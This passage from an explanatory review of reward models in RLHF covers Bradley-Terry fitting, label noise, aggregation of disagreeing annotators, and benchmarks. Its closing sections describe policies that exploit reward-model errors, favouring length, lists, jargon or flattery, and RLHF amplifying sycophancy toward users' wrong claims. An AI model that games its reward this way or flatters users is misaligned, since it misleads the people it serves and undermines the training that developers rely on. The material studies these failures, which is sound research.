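In another experiment, they varied how often the rejected item was obviously bad rather than nearly as good as the best. Both extremes lowered connectivity and accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing rejected items to maximize connectivity helped only when the true gaps were already large.

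They then trained reward heads on a frozen Llama 3.1 backbone, using 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets. They tested all the heads on pairs from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, labeled by another reward model.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
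| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF probably have low connectivity because they concentrate on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general requests. SHP gave better results despite its smaller margins. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF even though it had about a quarter of the connectivity. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test. Still, the results suggest that developers should collect comparisons that resemble the outputs they will need to score, even if other comparisons are easier to label.

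### Noisy labels and comparisons across prompts

Sun and colleagues ask whether developers need the Bradley-Terry loss. Choosing the best of several replies requires only ranking them correctly, and any increasing transformation of the true scores preserves that ranking. The researchers call this requirement order consistency. However, a policy trained to raise its average score also responds to the size of the gaps between scores.

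An alternative to the Bradley-Terry objective is to train an ordinary classifier. This method ignores the pairing, labels each preferred reply a win and each rejected reply a loss, and trains the classifier to predict the chance that a reply wins. The logarithm of the predicted odds is used as the reply's score. Developers can use any standard classification method, including decision trees, which do not fit easily into the Bradley-Terry setup.

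The researchers compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs. The runs covered six language models, two datasets, six levels of label noise and four dataset sizes from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. An existing reward model supplied the true scores, and a simulated annotator supplied the labels, making mistakes more often when the true scores were close. To test each trained reward model, they generated 500 replies to a prompt, selected the one the reward model scored highest, and measured how much its true score exceeded that of the language model's usual replies.

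The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as label errors increased, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With a moderate level of noise, the classifiers did better at every dataset size tested. This is somewhat surprising, because the simulated annotator made mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. A correct model of the annotator therefore doesn't guarantee the best result from limited data. The runs trained only small models on fixed features from a backbone, so the ranking might change when developers train the backbone too.

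In the same experiments, comparing replies to different prompts gave better reward models than the usual comparisons within one prompt. A language model's replies to the same prompt are often similar in quality, so annotators make more mistakes when comparing them. In a simple example from the paper, annotators label 67% of pairs correctly, or 78% if the spread in quality doubles. The benefit of comparing across prompts was largest when the researchers paired the two middle-ranked replies out of ten, and it mostly disappeared when they paired the best with the worst.

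Comparing replies to different prompts would also connect the scales that are otherwise separate for each prompt. But a person may have no clear answer to whether an email to a professor is better than a poem. The experiments don't show how people would handle such a question, because they used a simulated annotator that already had one scale for all replies.

### Comparisons and ratings on the same data

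The argument for collecting comparisons rather than ratings depends partly on how people judge, so a fair test needs both kinds of label for the same replies. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) report the first such test in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators hired for NVIDIA rated two replies to each prompt on a five-point scale, then marked one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. In almost half of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, they still consistently preferred one reply.

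Three to five people labeled most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments and removed pairs where even those differed widely or averaged out to no preference. This left 7,118 pairs and raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.49 to 0.88. The filtered dataset is cleaner but has fewer of the cases on which people disagree.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to predict the helpfulness ratings and compared this regression method with three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. The regular version uses only which response won. The margin version, which comes from Llama 2, subtracts the strength of the preference, m, from the gap before computing the loss. For a "much better" pair with m = 3, a gap of 2 has a gradient of 0.73 instead of 0.12. The scaled version multiplies the regular loss by m, which has the same effect as repeating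 the pair m times. Its gradient for this pair is 0.36, and it doesn't require the gap to reach a particular size.

These were the results in October 2024 on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known better reply:

| Training method | Starting from the language model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
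| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression and scaled Bradley-Terry differ by 0.3 points, too little to separate them on a test of this size. Training on ratings first and comparisons afterward worked best. A further adjustment to the weights raised the score to 94.1, at the time the highest of more than 140 models on the public leaderboard. The results don't strongly favor either form of label, but they suggest that recording preference strength is worthwhile if the loss uses it well.

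These scores are now out of date. The follow-up dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* has more than 40,000 samples and adds technical subjects, programming and languages other than English. On two harder tests, reward models trained on it scored 82.4% (RM-Bench) and 73.7% (JudgeBench), about ten points above the best previously reported results.

### Accuracy, calibration and usefulness

Most tests of reward models report pairwise accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred output gets the higher score. Noise in the labels limits this accuracy. If people choose the better of two replies 80% of the time, even a model that always scores the better reply higher will match only 80% of individual votes. This helps explain why a good model can agree with about 70% of Arena users' votes on websites but score above 90% on RewardBench, where the better answer is often clear.

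Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the two scores. Calibration measures whether the predicted probabilities match how often people choose the predicted winner. For example, when the model predicts an 80% preference, people should choose the predicted winner 80% of the time. Tripling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but turns a prediction of 80% into one of 98.5%. Developers can correct a uniform exaggeration by dividing all scores by a constant chosen on validation pairs, but a single constant cannot fix a model that is overconfident about essays and underconfident about code.

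Good calibration on pairs still doesn't tell developers whether a single reply is acceptable. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) therefore replaces the single score with a probability for each of several quality ratings, and uses some replies labeled good, normal or bad to give those ratings a fixed meaning. The paper also collects results that show how far benchmarks disagree, including these from older models:

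| Model | RewardBench | Human preferences in PPE | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 59.3 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4o, used as a judge | 86.7 | 67.1 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | 81.7 | 68.3 | 57.9 |

The model with the highest score on RewardBench does little better than chance on the human preferences. Known contamination (test material in the training data) may be part of the reason, and the paper also reports an average that excludes RewardBench. The tests also measure different things, since spotting an obvious error in a mathematical proof takes a different kind of judgment from predicting which chatbot reply a user will prefer.

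LMArena checked its benchmark, *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (PPE), against how well reward models work for training chatbots. The developers generated 128,000 replies to 8,000 prompts, used each reward model to pick preferred replies, and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each model's picks with DPO. People then cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting chatbots, without knowing which was which. This test shows directly whether a reward model leads to a better chatbot, but it costs far more than scoring a fixed list of pairs. It also covers only one way of using the scores, and a reward model that works well for DPO might work less well when a policy can search for high-scoring replies over many rounds.

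In their website experiments, Chi and colleagues trained one policy with a reward model that saw only code, and another with a reward model that saw only recordings of the website in use. To save money, they made these recordings by clicking and typing at random. Reward models that saw only these recordings agreed with 67% to 68% of users' votes, slightly below the code-only model's 69.7%. Yet the policy trained with the recording-only model wrote 35.7% less code, and 88.5% of its websites built successfully, compared with 81.3% for the policy trained with the code-only model.

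## What does the reward mean when people do not choose as the model assumes?

Maximum likelihood produces scores even when no Bradley-Terry model describes how annotators choose, a mismatch statisticians call misspecification. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predictions are closest in KL divergence to people's real choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it.

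The argument starts from a single pair. Suppose people choose A over B with probability q and the reward model predicts p. The average loss on this pair splits into two parts:

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) = H(q) + KL(q, p)

KL(q, p) = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

H(q) is the loss of a model that predicts q exactly. It depends only on how divided people are, so training can't reduce it. The KL divergence is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from q. If some Bradley-Terry model matches every q, training with unlimited data finds it. Otherwise training leaves errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and gives the most weight to the pairs that appear most often.

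### A fit that misses every pair

Suppose annotators compare three outputs, ten times per pair. A beats B 8 times, B beats C 7 times and A beats C 6 times. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C, so a model that matched the first two results exactly would have A beat C about 9 times in ten. With so few comparisons, chance could explain the mismatch, but assume that people really do choose at these rates.

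With C's score set to 0, the best fit gives B a score of 0.28 and A a score of 0.99. Its predictions miss all three observed rates by about 13 percentage points. The table also shows the fit when people choose at the same rates but the developers collect more comparisons of some pairs.

| Pair | Observed rate | Prediction with 10 comparisons per pair | With 100 of A and C | With 100 of A and B, and 100 of A and C |
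|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 67% | 61% | 76% |
| B over C | 70% | 57% | 51% | 35% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% | 62% | 64% |

Comparing A with C 100 times moves that prediction close to the observed 60%. A's score falls to 0.49 and B's to 0.04, so the model rates B and C almost equally. In the last column, the model ranks C above B, although people choose B over C 70% of the time. People's preferences are the same in every column. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell how much of the ranking reflects the annotators' preferences and how much reflects the choice of pairs.

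More data doesn't solve this problem. Pukdee and colleagues varied the number of comparisons for their 16 artificial items, using two sets of choice probabilities. The first set fit the Bradley-Terry model. The second did not, but it had the same closest Bradley-Terry fit as the first. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target for both sets. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second.

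### Winners and losers from separate sources

A perfect fit can also mislead. Suppose a developer builds each pair by drawing the winner from one source of replies and the loser, independently, from another. Write p₊(y|x) for the chance that the winning source gives reply y to prompt x, and p₋(y|x) for the losing source. The record "A beat B" then appears in proportion to p₊(A|x) × p₋(B|x), and "B beat A" in proportion to p₊(B|x) × p₋(A|x). Dividing one by the other gives the odds of A over B:

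odds = [p₊(A|x) / p₋(A|x)] / [p₊(B|x) / p₋(B|x)]

This is a ratio of one number for A to one number for B, which is exactly what the Bradley-Terry model requires. The score is the logarithm of that number, known as a log density ratio:

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x))

Developers create data like this when they label a strong chatbot's replies as winners and a weak chatbot's replies as losers. The score measures how much more likely the strong chatbot is to write a given reply than the weak one is. Suppose 40% of the strong chatbot's replies end with an offer of further help, 10% of the weak one's do, and their replies are otherwise alike. A reply with the offer scores log(0.4 / 0.1), or 1.39, and one without it scores log(0.6 / 0.9), or −0.41. The offer raises the score by about 1.8, even if nobody finds it useful.

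Pukdee and colleagues suggest using independence to check whether the Bradley-Terry model suits a dataset. A dataset clearly violates independence if its developer made each winner by editing the loser. Independence is hard to test for ordinary pairs of long texts.

### Pooling people who disagree

Most datasets combine labels from many people, and the reward model's input doesn't include who gave each label. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they were following or a passing mood.

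They prove that with hidden context, the Bradley-Terry loss ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a model that can give each option any score. In the three-output example, the best fit makes each output's predicted number of wins equal its actual number (14 for A, 9 for B and 7 for C). If every pair is equally common, a higher score always means more predicted wins, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by wins.

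The Borda count does not reflect how much the outcome matters to each person. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a lobby directly or go around the edge. The direct route saves 60% of people a few seconds, worth 1 point to each. The other 40% use wheelchairs or walking sticks and have to stop or swerve, a loss of 10 points each. On average, the direct route is worse by 3.4 points. But if everyone votes for the route that suits them, the direct route wins 60% of the comparisons and its score is 0.41 higher, whether the loss is 10 points or 1,000.

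Noise in people's choices can change this result. If the majority cares so little that it chooses the direct route only 73% of the time, while the minority always rejects it, the direct route's overall share falls to 44% and it loses. But once a group chooses the same way every time, greater harm to that group doesn't change the labels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example about a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the students who need the money.

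Fitting ratings by least squares would recover the average benefit if people could report their benefits on a common scale. The Borda count instead averages an option's percentile rank across people, where each person's percentile rank is the share of options they like less. This limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which is bad for the wheelchair users but could be good if the extreme group wanted something dangerous.

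The two methods produce the same ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every option. They can differ when people disagree more about some options than others. In one of the paper's simulations, each option is a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are worth their own value to everyone, while the rest are worth twice their value to half the people and nothing to the other half. An option at 0.9 is worth more on average than one at 0.79, but it wins only 50% of its comparisons, while the option at 0.79 wins 89%. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

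### Majority rule and its paradoxes

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, has several tests for ranking methods. One of them, Condorcet consistency, requires a method to rank an option first whenever a majority prefers it to each of the others. Such an option is called a Condorcet winner. The Bradley-Terry objective fails this test, as we can see by adding a third route through the lobby.

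The new, slow route also follows the edge, but the robot pauses for a long time at the door. Everyone likes it less than the plain edge route. The 60% rank the direct route first, the edge route second and the slow route last. The 40% prefer the edge route, then the slow route, then the direct one.

| Route | Against direct | Against edge | Against slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
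| Edge | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Slow | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The direct route is the Condorcet winner, but the edge route now has the highest Borda count. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts that people choose the edge route over the direct one 58% of the time, but they actually do so 40% of the time. The outcome is better for the wheelchair users only because someone added a route that nobody wants, and the size of the harm did not affect the result.

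Annotators can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer the slow route to the edge route, the direct route would come first with an average of 60%, followed by the slow route at 50% and the edge route at 40%.

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose a third of people rank three replies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each person's preferences are consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. With equally many comparisons per pair, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three replies the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either reply being preferred in every pair.

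Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it fails such basic tests. Their answer is that developers usually collect only one label per pair, so each observed win rate is 0% or 100%. If every pair of replies has exactly one label and one reply wins all its comparisons, the Bradley-Terry objective ranks that reply first. If the labels also form a consistent order, it recovers the whole order.

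This result applies to the collected labels, which may not reflect the wider population. Suppose a different randomly chosen person labels each pair of routes in the lobby. The direct route wins both its comparisons with probability 36%, the edge route does so with probability 40%, and the labels form a cycle with probability 24%. The guarantee holds in all three cases, but the direct route, the majority's favorite, ranks highest only in the first case.

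If each pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues propose taking the majority vote and training on the results. The scores then rank replies by how many others they beat in a majority vote, a method called the Copeland rule. This rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first, so it restores the direct route in the lobby example. But majority voting discards the difference between a 51% preference and a 99% one, so the scores become even less informative about how much people care.

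Their last proposal relies on a chatbot's ability to vary its replies. It divides people into groups, each with preferences that fit a Bradley-Terry model, and gives each group influence in proportion to its size. A simple approximation is to produce each reply as often as people rank it first. Standard RLHF does not do this in general. The idea seems reasonable for poems, but a robot that took the direct route 60% of the time would still harm the same people.

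No alternative rule removes every problem. Lambert's *Lecture 8* cites Arrow's 1950 impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic fairness criteria. Lambert also doubts that one number can represent even a single annotator's preferences, because they shift during labeling, depend on how a question is framed and can form cycles when the choice is complicated.

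### What people judge in a trajectory

When annotators compare two clips of a robot, the Bradley-Terry formula needs a score for each clip, usually the sum of the rewards at each moment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people respond more to regret, which measures how far the robot's choices fell short of the best available ones.

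To calculate regret, let V*(s) be the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from state s onward. If actions have predictable results, then:

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end))

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows it taking two steps toward the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a reward sum of −2, so a model based on sums predicts a 50/50 choice. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the robot wasted two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started.

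The difference matters most when danger is building. In an example from the paper, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall but ends before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. Suppose the crash has a reward of −100 and the scrape −5. The first clip has the higher reward sum, 0 against −5. But its regret is 100, because the car starts out safe and by the end can't avoid the crash. The second clip's regret is 0, because the car was already in danger and did as well as it could. Most people would probably prefer the second clip.

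Knox and colleagues tested both models on human preferences. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, with the rewards explained as dollar amounts, and then compared short clips. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted held-out choices with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the reward-sum model and 0.69 for guessing. Both models led to near-optimal policies with enough data, but the regret model did so more often with small datasets.

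The improvement in prediction is modest, and the regret model had an advantage in the experiment because the researchers had taught participants the true rewards. The model assumes that annotators can recognize a good decision. Regret is also harder to compute, since V* depends on the reward function that is still being learned.

Comparing reward sums for clips of equal length also can't reveal whether the same constant was added to the reward at every step, even though that constant can change the best behavior. If the robot gains 1 point per step instead of losing 1, it should avoid its goal forever. Regret distinguishes these two reward functions because they make different actions optimal.

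The two models agree when both clips start in the same state and run until the task ends, as long as actions have predictable results. Showing annotators complete paths from a shared start therefore avoids much of the problem. The models can still disagree when results depend on chance. For example, a robot might cut across a pedestrian's path and avoid a collision only because the pedestrian stops. The sum of rewards reflects the lucky outcome, while the general form of regret penalizes the decision to cross. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and the labeling interface.

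The follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines the case where people judge by regret but developers fit reward sums. The network then learns each action's advantage, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for the rest. An advantage already takes the future into account, so a robot could pick the action with the highest advantage at each moment. Developers misinterpret the network's output if they treat it as an ordinary reward and add it up over time.

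### Models with more than one number

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each reply's score with a list of numbers. In the simplest version, replies A and B get the pairs (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), and the formula uses a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ in place of the score gap. If the second number is always 1, this becomes a₁ − b₁, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Without that restriction, three replies whose pairs are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 form a cycle in which each beats the next about 70% of the time.

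The researchers built four datasets with artificial cycles, for example by preferring honest replies to truthful ones, truthful to helpful and helpful to honest. Their model predicted 100% of the test pairs correctly, compared with between 50% and 63% for Bradley-Terry models. A single score can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right. These results show that the model can represent cycles, but not how often real annotators form them.

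On RewardBench, the new model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small backbone, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. In all four final comparisons, chatbots trained with the new model beat a reference chatbot more often than those trained with Bradley-Terry did, but less often after a correction for reply length. In one case, their replies averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for the Bradley-Terry version. Even a better model can't provide a best reply to train toward if preferences are cyclic and every reply loses to some other reply.

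Another approach gives each reply a distribution of scores, so that a wide spread indicates disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

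| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, all labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed scores, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same model, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The average of the distribution did worse than a standard reward model. The benefit came from scoring each reply by the 1st percentile of its distribution, a pessimistic estimate that penalizes replies on which the two kinds of label conflict. The model also detected the conflict without being given data on which annotators had followed which instructions. It attributed 59% of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained on all the labels, compared with 37% when trained on the helpfulness labels alone and 47% on the harmlessness labels alone.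 The researchers did not train a chatbot with these scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protection would last if a chatbot were optimized to score well.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of representing each reply's reward as a distribution, in which every distribution has the same Gumbel shape and only its position varies. A more flexible distribution can have two peaks, one for each side of a disagreement. The paper's 32-billion-parameter model averaged 68.5% on three benchmarks, against 64.3% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. The two models come from different families, so the distribution may not explain the whole difference.

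Developers can also fit a separate reward model for each person, which stops one person's preferences from overriding another's. Kim and Choi (2026) did this in *To Go Far, Go Together* for simulated robots, with scripted users who preferred different speeds, heights or levels of energy use. Training a policy was much harder with some users' reward models than with others. Kim and Choi therefore trained policies in stages, using a policy that suited one user as the starting point for another. With 12 users and error-free labels, average satisfaction was between 0.32 and 0.51, compared with between 0.18 and 0.34 under ordinary training. Real people would each have to supply enough comparisons to fit their own model, and a robot in a shared lobby would still have to choose one route for everyone.

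### Is the right order enough?

A reward model with inaccurate probabilities can still pick the best of several replies if it ranks them correctly, a property Sun and colleagues call order consistency. In the three-output example with ten comparisons per pair, the model got every probability wrong but ranked A above B and B above C, as most annotators did. This defense of the Bradley-Terry model works when the model's errors are small compared with the real differences between outputs, but not when the order is wrong, as it was for B and C in the last column of the table.

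Even ranking outcomes correctly isn't enough when a policy has to weigh risks. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 points and a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 points or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 points on average, so it is the better choice. If the prize were 9 points, the gamble would be worth −0.5 on average, and the safe action would be better. People rank the outcomes the same way in both cases: winning, then safety, then losing. If they always choose the better outcome, we can't tell from their comparisons whether the policy should gamble.

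A reward model can also rank every pair correctly and still give a policy almost no training signal, because small changes in the policy's behavior barely affect the score, according to a 2025 result cited by Kim and Choi.

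## What happens when an AI system is optimized against the learned reward?

Training a policy against a reward model searches for outputs that the model scores highly. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and further optimization finds more outputs of both kinds. A reward model can therefore do well on test pairs, which were not chosen for their high scores, and still lead a policy to produce outputs that it overrates.

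Suppose a chatbot's replies to a prompt vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same standard deviation, and quality and error are both normally distributed. This reward model orders 75% of random pairs correctly. If the chatbot writes 1,000 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 4.6 above average, but only about 2.3 of that gain will be true quality, and the rest will be error.

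In this example, true quality still rises with the score, but it can fall when the search reaches outputs unlike the training data. For instance, longer answers may be better across the range that annotators saw, so the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in that range. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat both effects as forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They call the first effect regressional and the second extremal.

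Rare errors in the learned reward can do a lot of damage. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains an odd phrase that adds 5 points to the score for no good reason. The phrase hardly ever appears in test pairs, so it barely affects accuracy. But a batch of 1,000 replies has a 63% chance of containing it at least once. Reinforcement learning can make the phrase common, even with a KL penalty. If the penalty constant β is 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(5 / 0.5), or about 22,000, so it appears in 96% of replies.

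### The gold reward model experiment

Measuring overoptimization precisely takes many human labels, so Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the annotators with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights and treated its scores as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of replies by marking the reply with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

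They used two methods, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000. The reinforcement learning used PPO, a standard algorithm that changes the weights gradually.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the change in the gold score:

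best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a reflects the early improvement, and b reflects how quickly the proxy's errors offset it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the replies are no better than the original policy's. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different functional forms, so a good fit to the same data would prove little. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

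Larger proxies reached higher gold scores and had a smaller b. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as much new data brought an improvement, but repeating the same data four times did not. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

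Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so the same KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimization in both methods. The methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the source of its labels. Human annotators introduce a second gap, between what they choose and what people want, which optimization can also exploit.

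### How much does more preference data help?

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of dataset size, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. If developers collect M comparisons and allow the policy a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

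Their theory treats the policy as choosing from a large collection of possible replies. The replies' true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each reply is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The original policy chooses among the relevant replies without knowing their quality. Under these assumptions:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

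The proof limits the gain in two ways. The first uses the KL budget and a general inequality: the average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of exp(f). Let f be t times the chosen reply's quality above the mean, for any positive number t. The original policy's choice has nothing to do with quality, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives:

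gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels give no information about any other reply, so choosing an unlabeled one gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the 2pM relevant labeled replies. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and the 1 in the formula accounts for the option to choose an unlabeled reply. The same limit holds when the labels are noisy.

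Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles log M, so the data-limited ceiling rises by a factor of only about √2, or 1.4. The exact factor depends on p, and is 1.38 if every reply is relevant to every prompt and 1.8 if only 1% are.

Increasing K much beyond log(pM) can't raise this ceiling. The formula describes the best possible use of the labels, so it levels off instead of turning down like Gao's curves. A real reward model uses its labels less well, and optimizing past this point risks a decline.

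Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. They also tried "tilting", which reweights the same replies to approximate the result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

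The table shows how well four formulas fit the peak gold scores, where 1 is a perfect fit. In the noisy setting, 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking.

| Proxy, labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
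| 4 billion, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Growth in proportion to M or its square root clearly doesn't fit the data. The case for √(log M) over log M is weaker. The two fit about equally well for the smallest proxy, and the difference was statistically significant only for the larger proxies with exact labels. Each fit also uses just ten proxies. Because each has its own slope and intercept, the fits test the shape of the curve but not the factor of 1.4. The experiment used no human labels and no policy trained by reinforcement learning.

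### Length, lists and agreement

Some of the errors that a policy can exploit are well known. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite replies to make them longer, more like a list, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. They then compared the choices of four reward models and three language-model judges with those of human annotators, on 100 pairs for each feature.

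The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with the majority on more than 50% of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists, because people liked the lists too.

The training data is part of the cause. When only one reply in a training pair used jargon, annotators chose the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time. Jargon may accompany real expertise in ordinary replies, so a reward model can learn to reward the jargon itself, which a policy can add much more easily than expertise.

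Developers have tried for years to reduce length bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing wrong answers with short and long correct ones. An older model favored the long correct answers. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to remove length bias, penalized them and more often scored a wrong answer higher. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias at a time redirects optimization toward other features that correlate with quality in the data, most likely agreement with the user and expressed confidence.

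Fein and colleagues found that adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. To test whether reward models favor agreement with the user, they took questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favored the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, with a rate of 31% for the model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

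The researchers reduced the length and hedging biases without retraining the reward model. For length, they averaged the model's internal features over long answers and over short ones, took the difference as the "length direction", and removed that component before the reward head computed the score. The same method failed for the bias toward agreeing with users, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

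Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimization makes it worse. When optimization is weak, sycophancy rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores 1 point more than every correcting one. With a KL penalty constant of 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(1 / 0.5), or 7.4, and agrees 65% of the time. Lowering the constant to 0.25 raises this to 93%.

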